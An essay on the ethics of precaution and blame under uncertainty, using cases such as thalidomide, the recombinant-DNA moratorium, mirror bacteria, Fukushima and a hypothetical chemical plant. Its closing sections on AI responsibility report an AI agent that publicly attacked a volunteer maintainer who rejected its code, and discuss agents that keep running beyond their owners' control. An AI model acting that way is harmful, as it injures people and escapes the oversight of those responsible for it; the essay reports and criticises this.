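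But the standard of evidence must not be too high. Turner and Hartzell warn that the more evidence a principle requires, the less it applies to the uncertain dangers it was designed for. A sensible compromise would be to require a specific account of how the harm could occur, supported by more evidence than any similar account of harm from the precaution. Evidence that the harm is probable should not be necessary.

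### Who owes the precaution?

The Wingspread Statement says that people should take precautions but doesn't specify which people. Turner and Hartzell consider assigning the duty to anyone who carries out or contributes to the risky activity, but "contributes" could cover far too many people. For example, a shopper who unknowingly buys food made from genetically modified crops contributes to growing them.

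Van de Poel and Sand assign forward-looking responsibility only to people who know a feasible way to bring about the required result and can monitor it. Developers can nearly always refrain from releasing a product, funders can refuse to pay for it, and regulators can inspect it, so all three have duties. Shoppers can do very little, especially if a food product has no label.

Who should bear the cost of precaution is a separate question. If a poor country gives up a cheap pesticide partly to protect wildlife that richer countries value, it seems unfair for its farmers to bear the whole loss. Turner and Hartzell also distinguish refraining from an activity, making harm less likely, making it less severe, and repairing it afterwards. A developer could set money aside for repairs, but this is not a precaution against harms that nobody can repair.

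### Shifting the burden of proof

Vermeule's *Precautionary Constitutionalism* gives drug licensing and the approval of nuclear reactor designs as examples of placing the burden of uncertainty on a technology's proponents. Where the burden falls determines who must pay for tests and whether a product can be sold while the results are unclear. If critics bear it, a company can keep selling its product until they show that it is dangerous, but if the company bears it, the product stays off the market until the company shows that it is safe enough.

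The thalidomide case shows how much it matters whether a new drug can be sold by default. Under a 1938 law, an American company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. When Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the agency's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly rejected its safety data as inadequate, which restarted the 60-day period each time. She was concerned about reports of nerve damage and also asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. In November 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and it eventually harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Kelsey had been able to delay its sale without proving that it was harmful. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a new drug could not be sold until the agency approved it.

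Sunstein objects that a demand for proof of safety may be impossible to meet. No number of tests can show that a drug has no risk. Even if 3,000 patients take it without a particular side effect, the true rate could be close to 1 in 1,000. A regulator who demands certainty therefore bans the drug without saying so. To avoid this, regulators should say beforehand how much risk they will accept and what evidence would be enough.

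Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe may be far too high, and developers cannot run trials to measure the risk. They could meet the burden with well-established theory, as the physicists did for the atmosphere, or with containment that would hold even if their worst assumptions were true. Tests of harmless components may also help, if there is good reason to think they behave the same way in the complete system. If none of this is possible, the developers have not met the burden, however promising the technology is.

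The company should usually pay for the evidence, since it stands to profit, but it should not control the tests. After 1926, the lead industry paid for most of the American research on whether its product was safe. Shifting the burden of proof onto an industry that also chooses the researchers could easily increase the number of reassuring studies without improving safety.

### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

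Researchers sometimes accept this burden before any law requires it. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after a colleague, Robert Pollack, objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the second would join the DNA of animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria.

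The signatories could not enforce the moratorium, but researchers apparently observed it for the roughly seven months it lasted. In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safeguards for experiments they estimated to be more dangerous. They continued to defer some experiments, including those with highly dangerous pathogens. The American health agency then wrote the detailed rules that Morone and Woodhouse later admired.

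Most of those present were molecular biologists, along with a few lawyers and more than a dozen journalists. The organizers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Laboratory technicians and people living near the laboratories had no representatives, although they would have been among the first exposed to an escape. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, wrote to the conference to argue that the researchers should not decide the matter alone.

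In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a board of residents, including nurses, an engineer and the owner of a heating oil business. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work continue with some additional safeguards. Involving the public did not lead to the ban that many researchers had feared, and it gave the decision a legitimacy that Asilomar had lacked.

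Twenty years after Asilomar, Berg and Maxine Singer, another of its organizers, wrote that researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. This doesn't show that the moratorium was a mistake, because in 1974 nobody had good evidence about the danger and a seven-month delay did little harm. Keeping the original restrictions regardless of what researchers learned would have been a mistake. In its 2000 guidance, the European Commission said that authorities must review precautions as the science develops, yet two decades later the basic principles of European law on genetic modification still reflected the uncertainties of the 1970s.

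### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules have left-handed and right-handed forms that mirror each other. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, while DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror-image bacterium would reverse both. On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create one. Their article, *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, accompanied a technical report of about 300 pages.

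They feared that immune systems would often fail to recognize a mirror bacterium, because many defences depend on the shapes of molecules. Most of the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably not control it either. If it found enough to eat, it could spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The authors thought making one would take at least a decade. Some had previously hoped to make one, and Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her work towards a mirror cell.

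Gardiner's conditions fit this case unusually well. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of disaster, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the authors explain in detail how it could happen. Forgoing mirror cells also seems a small sacrifice. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. The authors wanted research on these molecules to continue.

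The precaution was itself risky, because a detailed public warning might give somebody the idea of building a weapon, and the authors could not withdraw it. Steel's consistency test requires people to take this risk into account. The authors could reasonably reply that researchers were already moving towards mirror cells and that staying silent would have let them continue without understanding the danger.

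"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria be prohibited, and that funders refuse to support it, unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead. Under the Asilomar guidelines, researchers could move to riskier experiments as they gained experience with safer ones, but the final test of mirror bacteria would require creating the organism. Researchers can study how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules, but reassuring results might not hold for a living bacterium that can multiply and evolve.

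The 38 authors could not decide the matter for everyone else, and called for a wider discussion with governments, industry and the public. Scientists, funders and policy specialists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium the same year, but its recommendations do not bind governments. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* included mirror life in its annual statement on threats to humanity, and noted that the international community still had no plan to deal with it.

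Researchers also disagree about where to stop. A mirror-image ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, could help chemists produce mirror drugs, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. Stopping before the ribosome would leave a wide margin of safety but could deprive patients of drugs they might need. Allowing it would make the last steps easier for anyone who ignored the warning. Patients, farmers and people in countries with weak health systems have a great deal at stake, but specialists have dominated the discussion so far.

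## Blame when the outcome was uncertain

A person who skips a precaution she owed to others has done wrong, even if she did not know whether harm would follow. How much blame she deserves depends partly on what she knew and intended, and perhaps on the outcome.

### Intention, recklessness and negligence

Suppose the manager of the solvent plant releases gas over the town so that frightened residents will sell her their land cheaply. She intends to harm them. If she instead knows that the hotter process might release gas but uses it anyway to finish an order on time, she is reckless, meaning that she knowingly takes an unjustified risk. If the danger never occurs to her, although any competent manager would have thought of it, she is negligent.

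People usually blame recklessness more than negligence, because a reckless person has considered the danger to others and gone ahead anyway. But negligence is not always less blameworthy. A manager who never thinks about the danger that gas poses to a nearby town may care less about the town than one who worries about the danger but misjudges the risk.

Whether someone is reckless depends on the justification for the risk as well as its size. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state laws, requires a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk for recklessness. A surgeon may operate on a consenting patient who will otherwise die, even if the operation has a 30% chance of killing him. A driver who speeds past a school to win a bet is reckless, though the chance that he kills a child is far smaller.

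### Developers who predict a catastrophe

In October 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization at perhaps 10% to 25%. His company continued to develop AI. The case for calling such conduct reckless can be set out as follows:

1. People are reckless if they knowingly expose others to a serious risk without adequate justification.
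2. A developer who estimates a 10% chance of global catastrophe and continues knows about the risk.
3. A 10% chance of global catastrophe is a serious risk.
4. The developer has no adequate justification for imposing it.
5. Therefore, the developer is reckless.

The estimate shows only that the developer knows about the risk. Most of the dispute is about whether anything could justify taking it. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people is 800 million expected deaths, so the benefits would have to be enormous, and some people think they are. Under Bostrom's model of life expectancy, a much higher risk would be acceptable, but only on the assumption that success would let people live for many centuries. Even then, most of the people exposed to the risk have not agreed to it.

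Anthropic's main defence is that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that it is better for developers who care about safety to be among the leaders. If that is true, an estimate of the risk from AI as a whole is little evidence of whether one developer is reckless. Amodei's figure, for example, included misuse by people and governments. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a company stays out, because its rivals will carry on. If the company develops better safeguards and its rivals copy them, its participation might reduce the chance to 17%. If it mainly makes its rivals hurry, the chance might rise to 24%. A public estimate of about 20% is compatible with either result, so a company that relies on this defence should also estimate how much its own participation changes the risk and explain how it reached that figure.

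A developer who sincerely believes a risk is justified can still be reckless in taking it. On the usual understanding, recklessness requires awareness of the risk, but whether the risk is justified does not depend on the person's own opinion. A driver who endangers a child to win a bet is reckless even if he honestly believes winning is worth the risk. Developers also have money and reputations at stake, which gives them reason to distrust their own conclusion that they should continue.

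A company is reckless because of what it knows, and a published risk estimate is only evidence of that knowledge. Blaming a company that published one therefore does not punish honesty, even though a company that published nothing would be harder to accuse. Keeping the estimate secret would be worse, because the people in danger would be less able to object. A company also cannot escape blame by persuading itself that the risk is tiny. Placani and Broadhead describe some theories that treat probability as a degree of belief but still require the belief to fit the evidence, and a developer's estimate should meet at least that requirement.

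### Blameworthy ignorance

Suppose a foreign plant that uses the same process sends the solvent company a warning about sudden rises in temperature. The safety manager takes it for a routine circular and never reads it. After the gas escapes, she says truthfully that she did not know about the danger.

The philosophers Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman have defended an argument that would often excuse her:

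1. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is blameworthy for it only if she is blameworthy for her ignorance.
2. She is blameworthy for her ignorance only if it results from something earlier for which she is blameworthy.
3. If she did not know that the earlier conduct was wrong either, the same reasoning applies to it.
4. Therefore, blame must trace back to something she did while knowing that it was wrong.

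Under this argument, people can blame the safety manager if she knew she ought to read the warning and went home early instead, but not if she honestly thought the warning was unimportant, unless that belief came from an earlier fault that she recognized as a fault. Rosen concluded that people can seldom be confident that anyone is blameworthy, because they can seldom tell whether a wrongdoer knew she was doing wrong.

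George Sher rejects this view in *Who Knew?* (2009). In one of his examples, a mother leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A dispute at the school distracts her, and she forgets the dog for hours. She never decides to take a risk, but most people blame her. Sher holds that a person can be responsible for failing to notice something if the failure falls below a standard that applies to her and results from the attitudes and traits that make her who she is.

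Rosen and Zimmerman could reply that it is unfair to blame the mother for something that never crossed her mind, since she could not decide to remember it. This reply has some force for a single lapse, but much less when a company has months to investigate and employs people to do so. William FitzPatrick, another critic of the argument, thinks ignorance can be blameworthy when it comes from faults such as arrogance, laziness or a lack of curiosity, provided the person could reasonably have been expected to do better. An executive who cancels safety tests because he thinks they are a waste of money may sincerely believe he is doing nothing wrong, but if his sincerity excused him, executives would be harder to blame the more complacent they were.

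How much a developer should investigate depends on how difficult or expensive it would be to find out and on what could go wrong. A toy manufacturer does not have to read every obscure journal for evidence that its paint is harmful, but a company whose product could poison a city should look much harder and ask outsiders to look for dangers it has missed.

A developer is not to blame for failing to run a test that nobody knew how to run. But if he knows that he does not understand the technology, his ignorance does not excuse him. He knows that he is exposing people to a danger he cannot measure, and he may be reckless to continue.

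### Foreseeable kinds of harm

After an accident, those responsible often claim that nobody could have foreseen it, which is nearly always true of the exact sequence of events. In 1958 Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it, and went for a break. Two boys went in to explore. A lamp fell down the hole and caused an explosion that badly burned one of them. Judges accepted that nobody would have expected the explosion. But anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp, and in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) the House of Lords decided that this was enough to make the Post Office liable.

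It is hard to decide how broadly to describe the kind of harm. Every accident is foreseeable if the harm is described as "something bad", and almost none are if it is described as "an explosion of paraffin vapour in a manhole". A useful test is whether the precautions called for by the foreseeable danger would probably have prevented the actual accident. Someone watching the tent would have kept the boys away from the lamps, whatever harm the lamps might have caused. Similarly, the solvent company's chemist thought that at worst a vessel might burst. Reporting the temperature jumps was the obvious response to that danger, and it might also have saved the town.

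This does not cover every case. Suppose the company had fenced off the vessel to protect its workers from a burst, and gas had then drifted over the fence. If a burst was the only danger that anyone could reasonably have anticipated, the company took the precautions it should have. It would be wrong to blame the company for the gas merely because both dangers came from the same vessel.

### Two firms and one gamble

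Two chemical companies, Alder and Birch, each run an identical plant beside a town. Each learns that a worn valve has a one-in-ten chance of failing before the next inspection, but keeps the plant running to save money. Alder's valve fails and kills forty people. Birch's valve holds, and an engineer replaces it at the inspection. Most people would blame Alder far more, although both companies made the same decision with the same information.

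This is an example of moral luck, in which judgments of people seem to depend on results they did not control. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made the problem famous in two papers in 1976. Nagel compared a drunk driver who swerves onto the pavement and kills a pedestrian with one who swerves onto an empty pavement. He thought people cannot easily give up either the principle that nobody is to blame for what they don't control or the practice of putting more blame on the driver who kills someone.

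Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art on a tropical island. Williams argued that only success as an artist could justify the decision, and the painter cannot know beforehand whether he will succeed. A developer might similarly hope that a wonderful result will justify the gamble. But Williams added that even a successful painter may be unable to justify himself to the family he abandoned. The people of Birch's town could likewise complain about the valve, even though they are all still alive.

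Zimmerman answers that Alder is responsible for more things than Birch, since it is responsible for forty deaths, but is not more blameworthy. This seems right about the decision itself. Alder owes the victims' families apologies and compensation that Birch does not owe anyone, but both companies can still have shown the same indifference to human life. Before anyone investigates, it is also reasonable to suspect that a company whose plant exploded was less careful than one whose plant did not. Once investigators establish that the two were equally careless, the explosion is no further evidence against Alder.

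David Lewis suggested in 1989 that punishing people more severely for a bad result is like making them enter a lottery. Before the valve fails, Alder and Birch face the same chance of the heavier punishment, so perhaps neither can complain of unfair treatment. But the lottery cannot work if the bad result leaves nobody to carry out the punishment.

If people blame companies only for bad outcomes, about nine out of ten companies that take such a gamble will escape blame. They will probably keep their managers and their methods, and other companies may copy them because they seem successful. The problem is even worse when a gamble could kill everyone, because people will be alive to judge it only if it turned out well. A society that blamed only bad outcomes would never blame anyone for taking such a gamble, so it has to judge the decisions of people whose gambles turned out well.

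### Near misses

People are not very good at judging a decision separately from its outcome. In a 2008 study, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked volunteers to evaluate the manager of a space mission, whose decisions were the same in every version. When the mission escaped failure only by luck, volunteers judged the manager much as they judged one whose mission had simply succeeded, and more favourably than one whose mission had failed.

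A near miss is not always evidence of a fault. When a pressure valve opens as designed and prevents an explosion, the precautions have worked. But if an explosion is avoided only because a passing electrician happens to notice a strange noise, the company was lucky, and somebody should find out why its precautions were not enough.

Blaming people for near misses can also make them hide the evidence. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and other aviation workers can report their mistakes. The aviation regulator generally does not penalize people for unintentional violations that they report promptly, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Developers of other dangerous technologies could adopt a similar policy. The solvent company, for example, could promise not to punish a chemist who reports a jump in temperature, even if his mistake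 caused it, but dismiss one who leaves it out of his report. Directors who read the report and do nothing would deserve blame whether or not the plant exploded.

### What TEPCO knew before Fukushima

The reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant stood on ground 10 metres above the local reference sea level. In July 2002, a Japanese government body that studies earthquakes concluded that a large tsunami-causing earthquake could occur anywhere along a long stretch of ocean trench, including off Fukushima. It estimated a chance of about 20% that one would occur somewhere on that stretch within 30 years.

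According to the Tokyo High Court's 2025 judgment in a shareholder suit, there was no record of such an earthquake off Fukushima. In 2003 the government body graded its confidence in where and how often they would occur as C, or "somewhat low", on a scale from A to D. But in a 2004 survey, seismologists on average gave 60% weight to the view that such earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench.

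In spring 2008, a contractor told the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), that based on the government's assessment, a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the southern edge of the site. Engineers presented the estimate to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, on 10 June. They told him that the assessment had no clear scientific proof but nobody could rule it out, and that TEPCO would have to use it to pass a safety review. A wall alone would have to be about 10 metres high to keep the water out. The figure surprised Muto and the staff from other departments. Muto asked for more information, including which permits an offshore breakwater would need, and did not decide whether to build anything.

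By early August, he had told his superior, Ichiro Takekuro, that TEPCO would ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the assessment and would build whatever protection its conclusions required. The plant kept running in the meantime. TEPCO did not report the estimate to the government until 7 March 2011. Four days later, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site and cut off the power that cooled the reactors, and three of them melted down.

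*News Watch*, published by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, claims that senior managers had approved protective measures and that the executives then delayed or rejected them. The High Court found instead that executives at a meeting in February 2008 had received a brief explanation of a lower estimate, at least 7.7 metres, but had not approved any policy. The head of TEPCO's earthquake centre had told prosecutors otherwise, but the court thought he might have been trying to reduce his own responsibility.

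### The criminal trial

Public prosecutors twice declined to charge the executives. A citizens' panel overruled them, and court-appointed lawyers prosecuted Muto, Takekuro and the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata. The charges concerned 13 people injured in explosions at the plant and 44 patients who died because of the evacuation. All three argued that the information had been unreliable. "It is difficult to deal with issues that are uncertain and obscure," Takekuro said at the trial, according to TRT World's *Japan court acquits ex-TEPCO bosses over Fukushima disaster*.

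The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2019, and the High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023. Katsumata died in 2024, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court of Japan (2025) dismissed the final appeal against the other two. It accepted the lower courts' conclusion that the assessment had not shown a "realistic possibility" of a tsunami higher than 10 metres, partly because it lacked positive support and public authorities had not fully adopted it.

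The courts judged whether the danger was foreseeable enough to require a particular precaution. The prosecution had not proved that TEPCO could have finished sea walls and other protection in time, so the courts had to decide only whether the executives should have shut down the plant until the work was complete. The High Court considered a shutdown a drastic step for a company with a legal duty to supply electricity, and thought that requiring one would take a correspondingly strong warning.

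The prosecution replied that the public expected absolute safety from nuclear power. The criminal law scholar Maeda (2025) defends the courts' approach in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, a commentary on the ruling. He thinks judges must weigh the value of an activity, the gravity of the possible harm, how foreseeable it was and how much care the public demands. In his view, a vague fear of disaster is not enough for a criminal conviction. He acknowledges that some people think the criminal law should tolerate no risk from nuclear plants.

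Justice Koichi Kusano agreed with the acquittals but suggested that the prosecution might have brought a different charge. He thought TEPCO had a duty to report the 15.7-metre estimate promptly. The government could then have ordered the company to protect the plant. The reactors would have had to stop for regular inspections within 13 months and could not have restarted until the protection was finished, so they might all have been shut down when the tsunami arrived. Kusano cautioned that the government might not have issued the order quickly.

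### The shareholders' suit

In a separate case, TEPCO shareholders sued former executives on the company's behalf. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen, about $94 billion at the time. The presiding judge said they had "fundamentally lacked safety awareness and a sense of responsibility" (Yamaguchi, *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis*, 2022). Besides a shutdown, the court considered measures such as making important rooms watertight. It found that TEPCO could have completed these in about two years (The Asahi Shimbun, *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction*, 2022). The court did not hold a fifth executive liable because his failure began only in mid-2010, probably too late for protective work to prevent the accident.

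The Tokyo High Court reversed the decision on 6 June 2025. It accepted that a severe nuclear accident could threaten Japan's survival, but said this had to be weighed against the importance of supplying electricity. It found that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, a 2026 review, mentions no later ruling in the shareholders' suit. It reports that in January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine suits by evacuees, in which high courts had held TEPCO liable but not the government. TEPCO must compensate evacuees regardless of negligence. In September 2026 a court ordered it to pay another 90 million yen, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations*.

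### Must moral blame follow the courts?

The courts were right that a costly precaution requires a stronger warning than a cheap one, so a weak warning can be enough to require a cheap precaution. Reporting the estimate to the government would have cost TEPCO very little. Waterproofing rooms would have cost more, but far less than closing the plant. Even if the executives were not to blame for keeping the reactors running, they could be to blame for failing to take these smaller steps while the engineers' society studied the question.

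A criminal court also has to acquit when there is reasonable doubt, and can consider only the conduct charged. The shareholders' suit concerned what the executives owed to TEPCO. Neither case directly addressed what the executives owed to the people living near the plant, who could reasonably have expected someone to tell the authorities that the reactors might flood.

There are reasons to be cautious about blaming the executives. Readers of the engineers' presentation now know what happened next, so the warning may seem clearer to them than it did in 2008. The earthquake was also much larger than the one in the estimate, which had put the wave directly in front of the four reactors at only 9.3 metres, below ground level. A wall designed for that wave might not have kept out the real one. But the engineers had warned of this kind of accident, in which flooding cuts off the reactors' cooling,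 and watertight rooms could have helped wherever the water came from.

The fairest way to judge the executives is to imagine that the tsunami had come twenty years later, after TEPCO had built its defences. They would have made the same decisions on the same evidence, so if it was wrong to take nearly three years to report the estimate, it would have been just as wrong in that case, even though probably nobody outside the company would have asked about the delay.

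## Sharing responsibility among many contributors

Prosecutors in the Fukushima case could name three executives to put on trial, but a powerful technology is often the work of thousands of people, and after a disaster each of them may have a reasonable excuse. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government, called this the problem of many hands. *Moral Responsibility in R&D Networks* (Doorn, 2011) explains that so many officials contribute to a government policy that outsiders may not find anyone who independently decided on it and carried it out.

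### Ten defensible decisions

Suppose the solvent company has run another of its processes for years without trouble. The reaction normally peaks at 70°C and runs out of control at 100°C, which leaves a margin of 30 degrees. Anyone who wants to change the process must show that the change adds less than 5 degrees to the peak, even on a very hot day. Over six years, ten people each make a change that adds 4 degrees.

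| Person | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chemist | Uses a purer catalyst | It produces less toxic waste |
| Buyer | Switches to another coolant | It is safer for workers to handle |
| Mechanic | Slows the cooling pump | Vibration was cracking a pipe |
| Environmental officer | Draws less cold water from the river | Fish were dying |
| Architect | Encloses the reactor | Neighbours complained about the noise |
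| Maintenance planner | Has the cooling pipes cleaned less often | Cleaners spend less time in a dangerous space |
| Control engineer | Lengthens the delay before an alarm sounds | False alarms were distracting operators |
| Shift supervisor | Has one operator watch two reactors | Operators were working too many nights |
| Production manager | Raises output slightly | Hospitals need more solvent |
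| Finance director | Keeps the cooling unit for another year | It is well within its rated life |

Together the changes add 40 degrees. On the first very hot day the reaction runs out of control, and the gas kills forty people. All ten measured the effect of their change honestly and followed the rule. The figures were in ten separate files, and it was nobody's job to add them up. The rule dates from a time when the company changed the process about once a decade, and the manager who wrote it has since died.

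Each of the ten can also truthfully say that refusing alone would not have saved anyone. The peak would still have been 106°C with one change removed and 102°C with two removed. Saving anyone would have required at least three people to refuse.

### Spread thin, hard to find, or missing

Blame cannot be divided among contributors the way a court can divide a bill for damages, though some people would say that each of the ten people at the plant bears a tenth of the responsibility. If ten people knowingly push a car over a cliff with someone inside, each is to blame for a killing, and an eleventh helper would not make the others less guilty. The people at the plant deserve little or no blame because they had good reasons and did not know the danger, and that would be just as true if there had been only three of them.

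In other cases somebody is to blame, but outsiders struggle to find out who. Doorn describes an accident in Texas in 1982, when riggers were lifting the last section of a television antenna. Equipment attached to the section got in the way of the lifting cables. The antenna's manufacturer refused to let the riggers remove it, because it had been held liable on an earlier job when such equipment was badly refitted. The manufacturer also refused to check the riggers' solution, again for fear of liability. The riggers fitted a makeshift extension, its bolts failed, and five people died.

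The riggers had underestimated the stress on the bolts by a factor of seven, and the bolts had only half the strength they should have had. Full-strength bolts would also have failed unless the riggers had allowed a safety margin of more than sevenfold. Only the bolt manufacturer paid, in an out-of-court settlement, but all three firms had some responsibility for the deaths.

Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computing makes it particularly easy to lose sight of who is responsible for harm. Many people write each program, programmers treat bugs as inevitable, users blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. She thought society should resist these habits and keep demanding that someone answer for the harm.

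At the solvent plant, even a perfect investigation would not find any individual to blame. *The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011) defines the problem as a gap in the distribution of responsibility, with climate change as its example. A later book by van de Poel and others, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, limits the problem to cases where people can reasonably hold a collective, but no individual, morally responsible for an outcome. The plant fits this narrower definition only if the company itself can be to blame. If it cannot, there is no missing blame to account for, just as there is none after an earthquake.

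### Can a company be to blame?

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organization can itself be morally responsible. In their view, it is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally important choice, can understand and judge its options, and controls which one it takes. They also argue that an organization's judgments can differ from those of its members. Pettit's example was an employee-owned firm voting on a safety measure, but the same could happen when three directors decide whether to launch a product.

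| | Are the tests adequate? | Is the emergency plan adequate? | Are the benefits large enough? | Should the company launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | No | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | **No** |
| Third director | Yes | Yes | No | **No** |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

If the company votes on the first three questions separately and launches when all the answers are yes, it will launch a product that every director thinks it should hold back.

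Individualist critics reply that only people act. Manuel Velasquez argued that a person is morally responsible for an action if she carries it out with her own body and from her own intention, and a company has no body. Critics can also point out that each director could see where the votes were leading and could have objected to the rule, so it is hard to believe that all three are blameless.

The solvent plant is a harder case for the critics. None of the ten people knew the total, but the company had every figure in its files and the authority to stop any of the changes. It could have kept a running total, but it reviewed the changes one at a time for six years, which seems a good reason to blame it. Blaming the company also has a practical purpose, since only the company can apologize on its own behalf and change its procedures. An individualist can demand the same changes without calling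 the company guilty, so the two sides may disagree less in practice than they seem to.

Blaming a company should not excuse the individuals in it. List and Pettit accept that people can also be responsible for designing an organization badly or for carrying out its wrongful decisions. Executives are often the only people who can see how separate decisions fit together, so they have a duty to find out. An executive who avoids finding out may be to blame for her ignorance. Engineers usually see only their own part of the work. They owe others an honest account of it, including their assumptions about the other parts, and they should refuse to approve anything they know is unsafe.

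Investors can set conditions before they pay. Even a small shareholder's money may matter, as an example that Jonathan Glover published in 1975 suggests. A hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The following week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers go just as hungry. Still, a small shareholder may be able to do little more than vote or sell. A controlling shareholder can do much more, which is one reason the American parent company's role mattered at Bhopal.

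### Machines their makers cannot predict

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that keep learning while in use create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they can control, and a manufacturer cannot control behaviour that depends on what a machine learns later. The user cannot predict it either, and the machine is not the kind of thing that can be blamed. Society would then have to either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

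The usual reply is that people still choose to build, train and release the machine. A developer who knows he cannot predict what a machine will do can keep it off the market. *Product liability*, an editorial in the newspaper DT Next, similarly argues that companies should not release programs they cannot trust to stay within the law.

*Mele's Digital Zygote* argues that human actions are, strictly speaking, just as unforeseeable as those of machines, because they depend on the interaction of about 80 billion parameters in the brain. On this view, unpredictability is no reason to suppose that machines create a responsibility gap. This weakens Matthias's argument, but it does not show that the developer is responsible. Parents cannot foresee what their adult children will do either, and people seldom blame them for it.

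Sometimes the responsible person stays hidden. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* describes an AI agent that offered code to Matplotlib, a programming library. When the volunteer Scott Shambaugh rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him. Its owner later contacted him anonymously and said the agent had acted on its own with little oversight. That is a poor excuse, because the owner chose to give it so little oversight.

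*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. The paper comes from researchers at Google DeepMind, itself an AI developer, and the University of Toronto. It suggests borrowing from maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship when its owner is out of reach. A court could similarly seize an agent's funds or shut down its software. These measures might compensate the victims, but they would not settle who was to blame for releasing an agent that could outlive its owner. Truthdig warns that treating such systems as persons invites "responsibility laundering", in which people blame the machine for what they set in motion.

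### Hilbert's five layers

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) traces AI systems back to the human choices that shaped them and divides those choices into five layers.

| Layer | Choices | Who makes them |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the system learns to achieve | Investors and developers |
| Training | Data, design and corrective feedback | Developers |
| Deployment | Purpose, audience, instructions and safeguards | Companies that offer the system |
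| Use | Requests, including deliberate misuse | Users |
| Continuing care | Watching for harm and correcting it | Users and operators |

One of his examples is an American program that decided which patients should receive extra care. Its designers trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost, rather than how ill the patient was. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help. Nobody intended this, but it followed from an objective that people chose and could have chosen differently.

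Hilbert compares an AI system to a die with an enormous number of sides. Someone who makes a one-sided die knows how it will land. The maker of an ordinary die chooses only the range of results, but if she knows that an unlucky run of throws would do damage, she must at least warn people. For each layer, Hilbert asks whether a choice belongs to a particular party, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and how much responsibility that party should bear. He thinks the chain of human choices would break only if a system could replace its objectives with ones not derived from any human input, and he says no existing system can do this.

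His account is a good answer to the claim that a machine acted entirely by itself. But an unbroken chain of choices, like the one formed by the ten people at the solvent plant, does not guarantee that anyone in it did wrong. Hilbert acknowledges gaps in how the law handles systems built by several firms, proof of fault inside an opaque model, and harms that appear only after release. He also notes that lawsuits take years, and discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI.

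Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* also notes that a person may give a task to an agent that divides it among thousands of other agents, and that nobody can then easily reconstruct who or what decided each step. Developers can make this easier by keeping records, if they plan for it before release.

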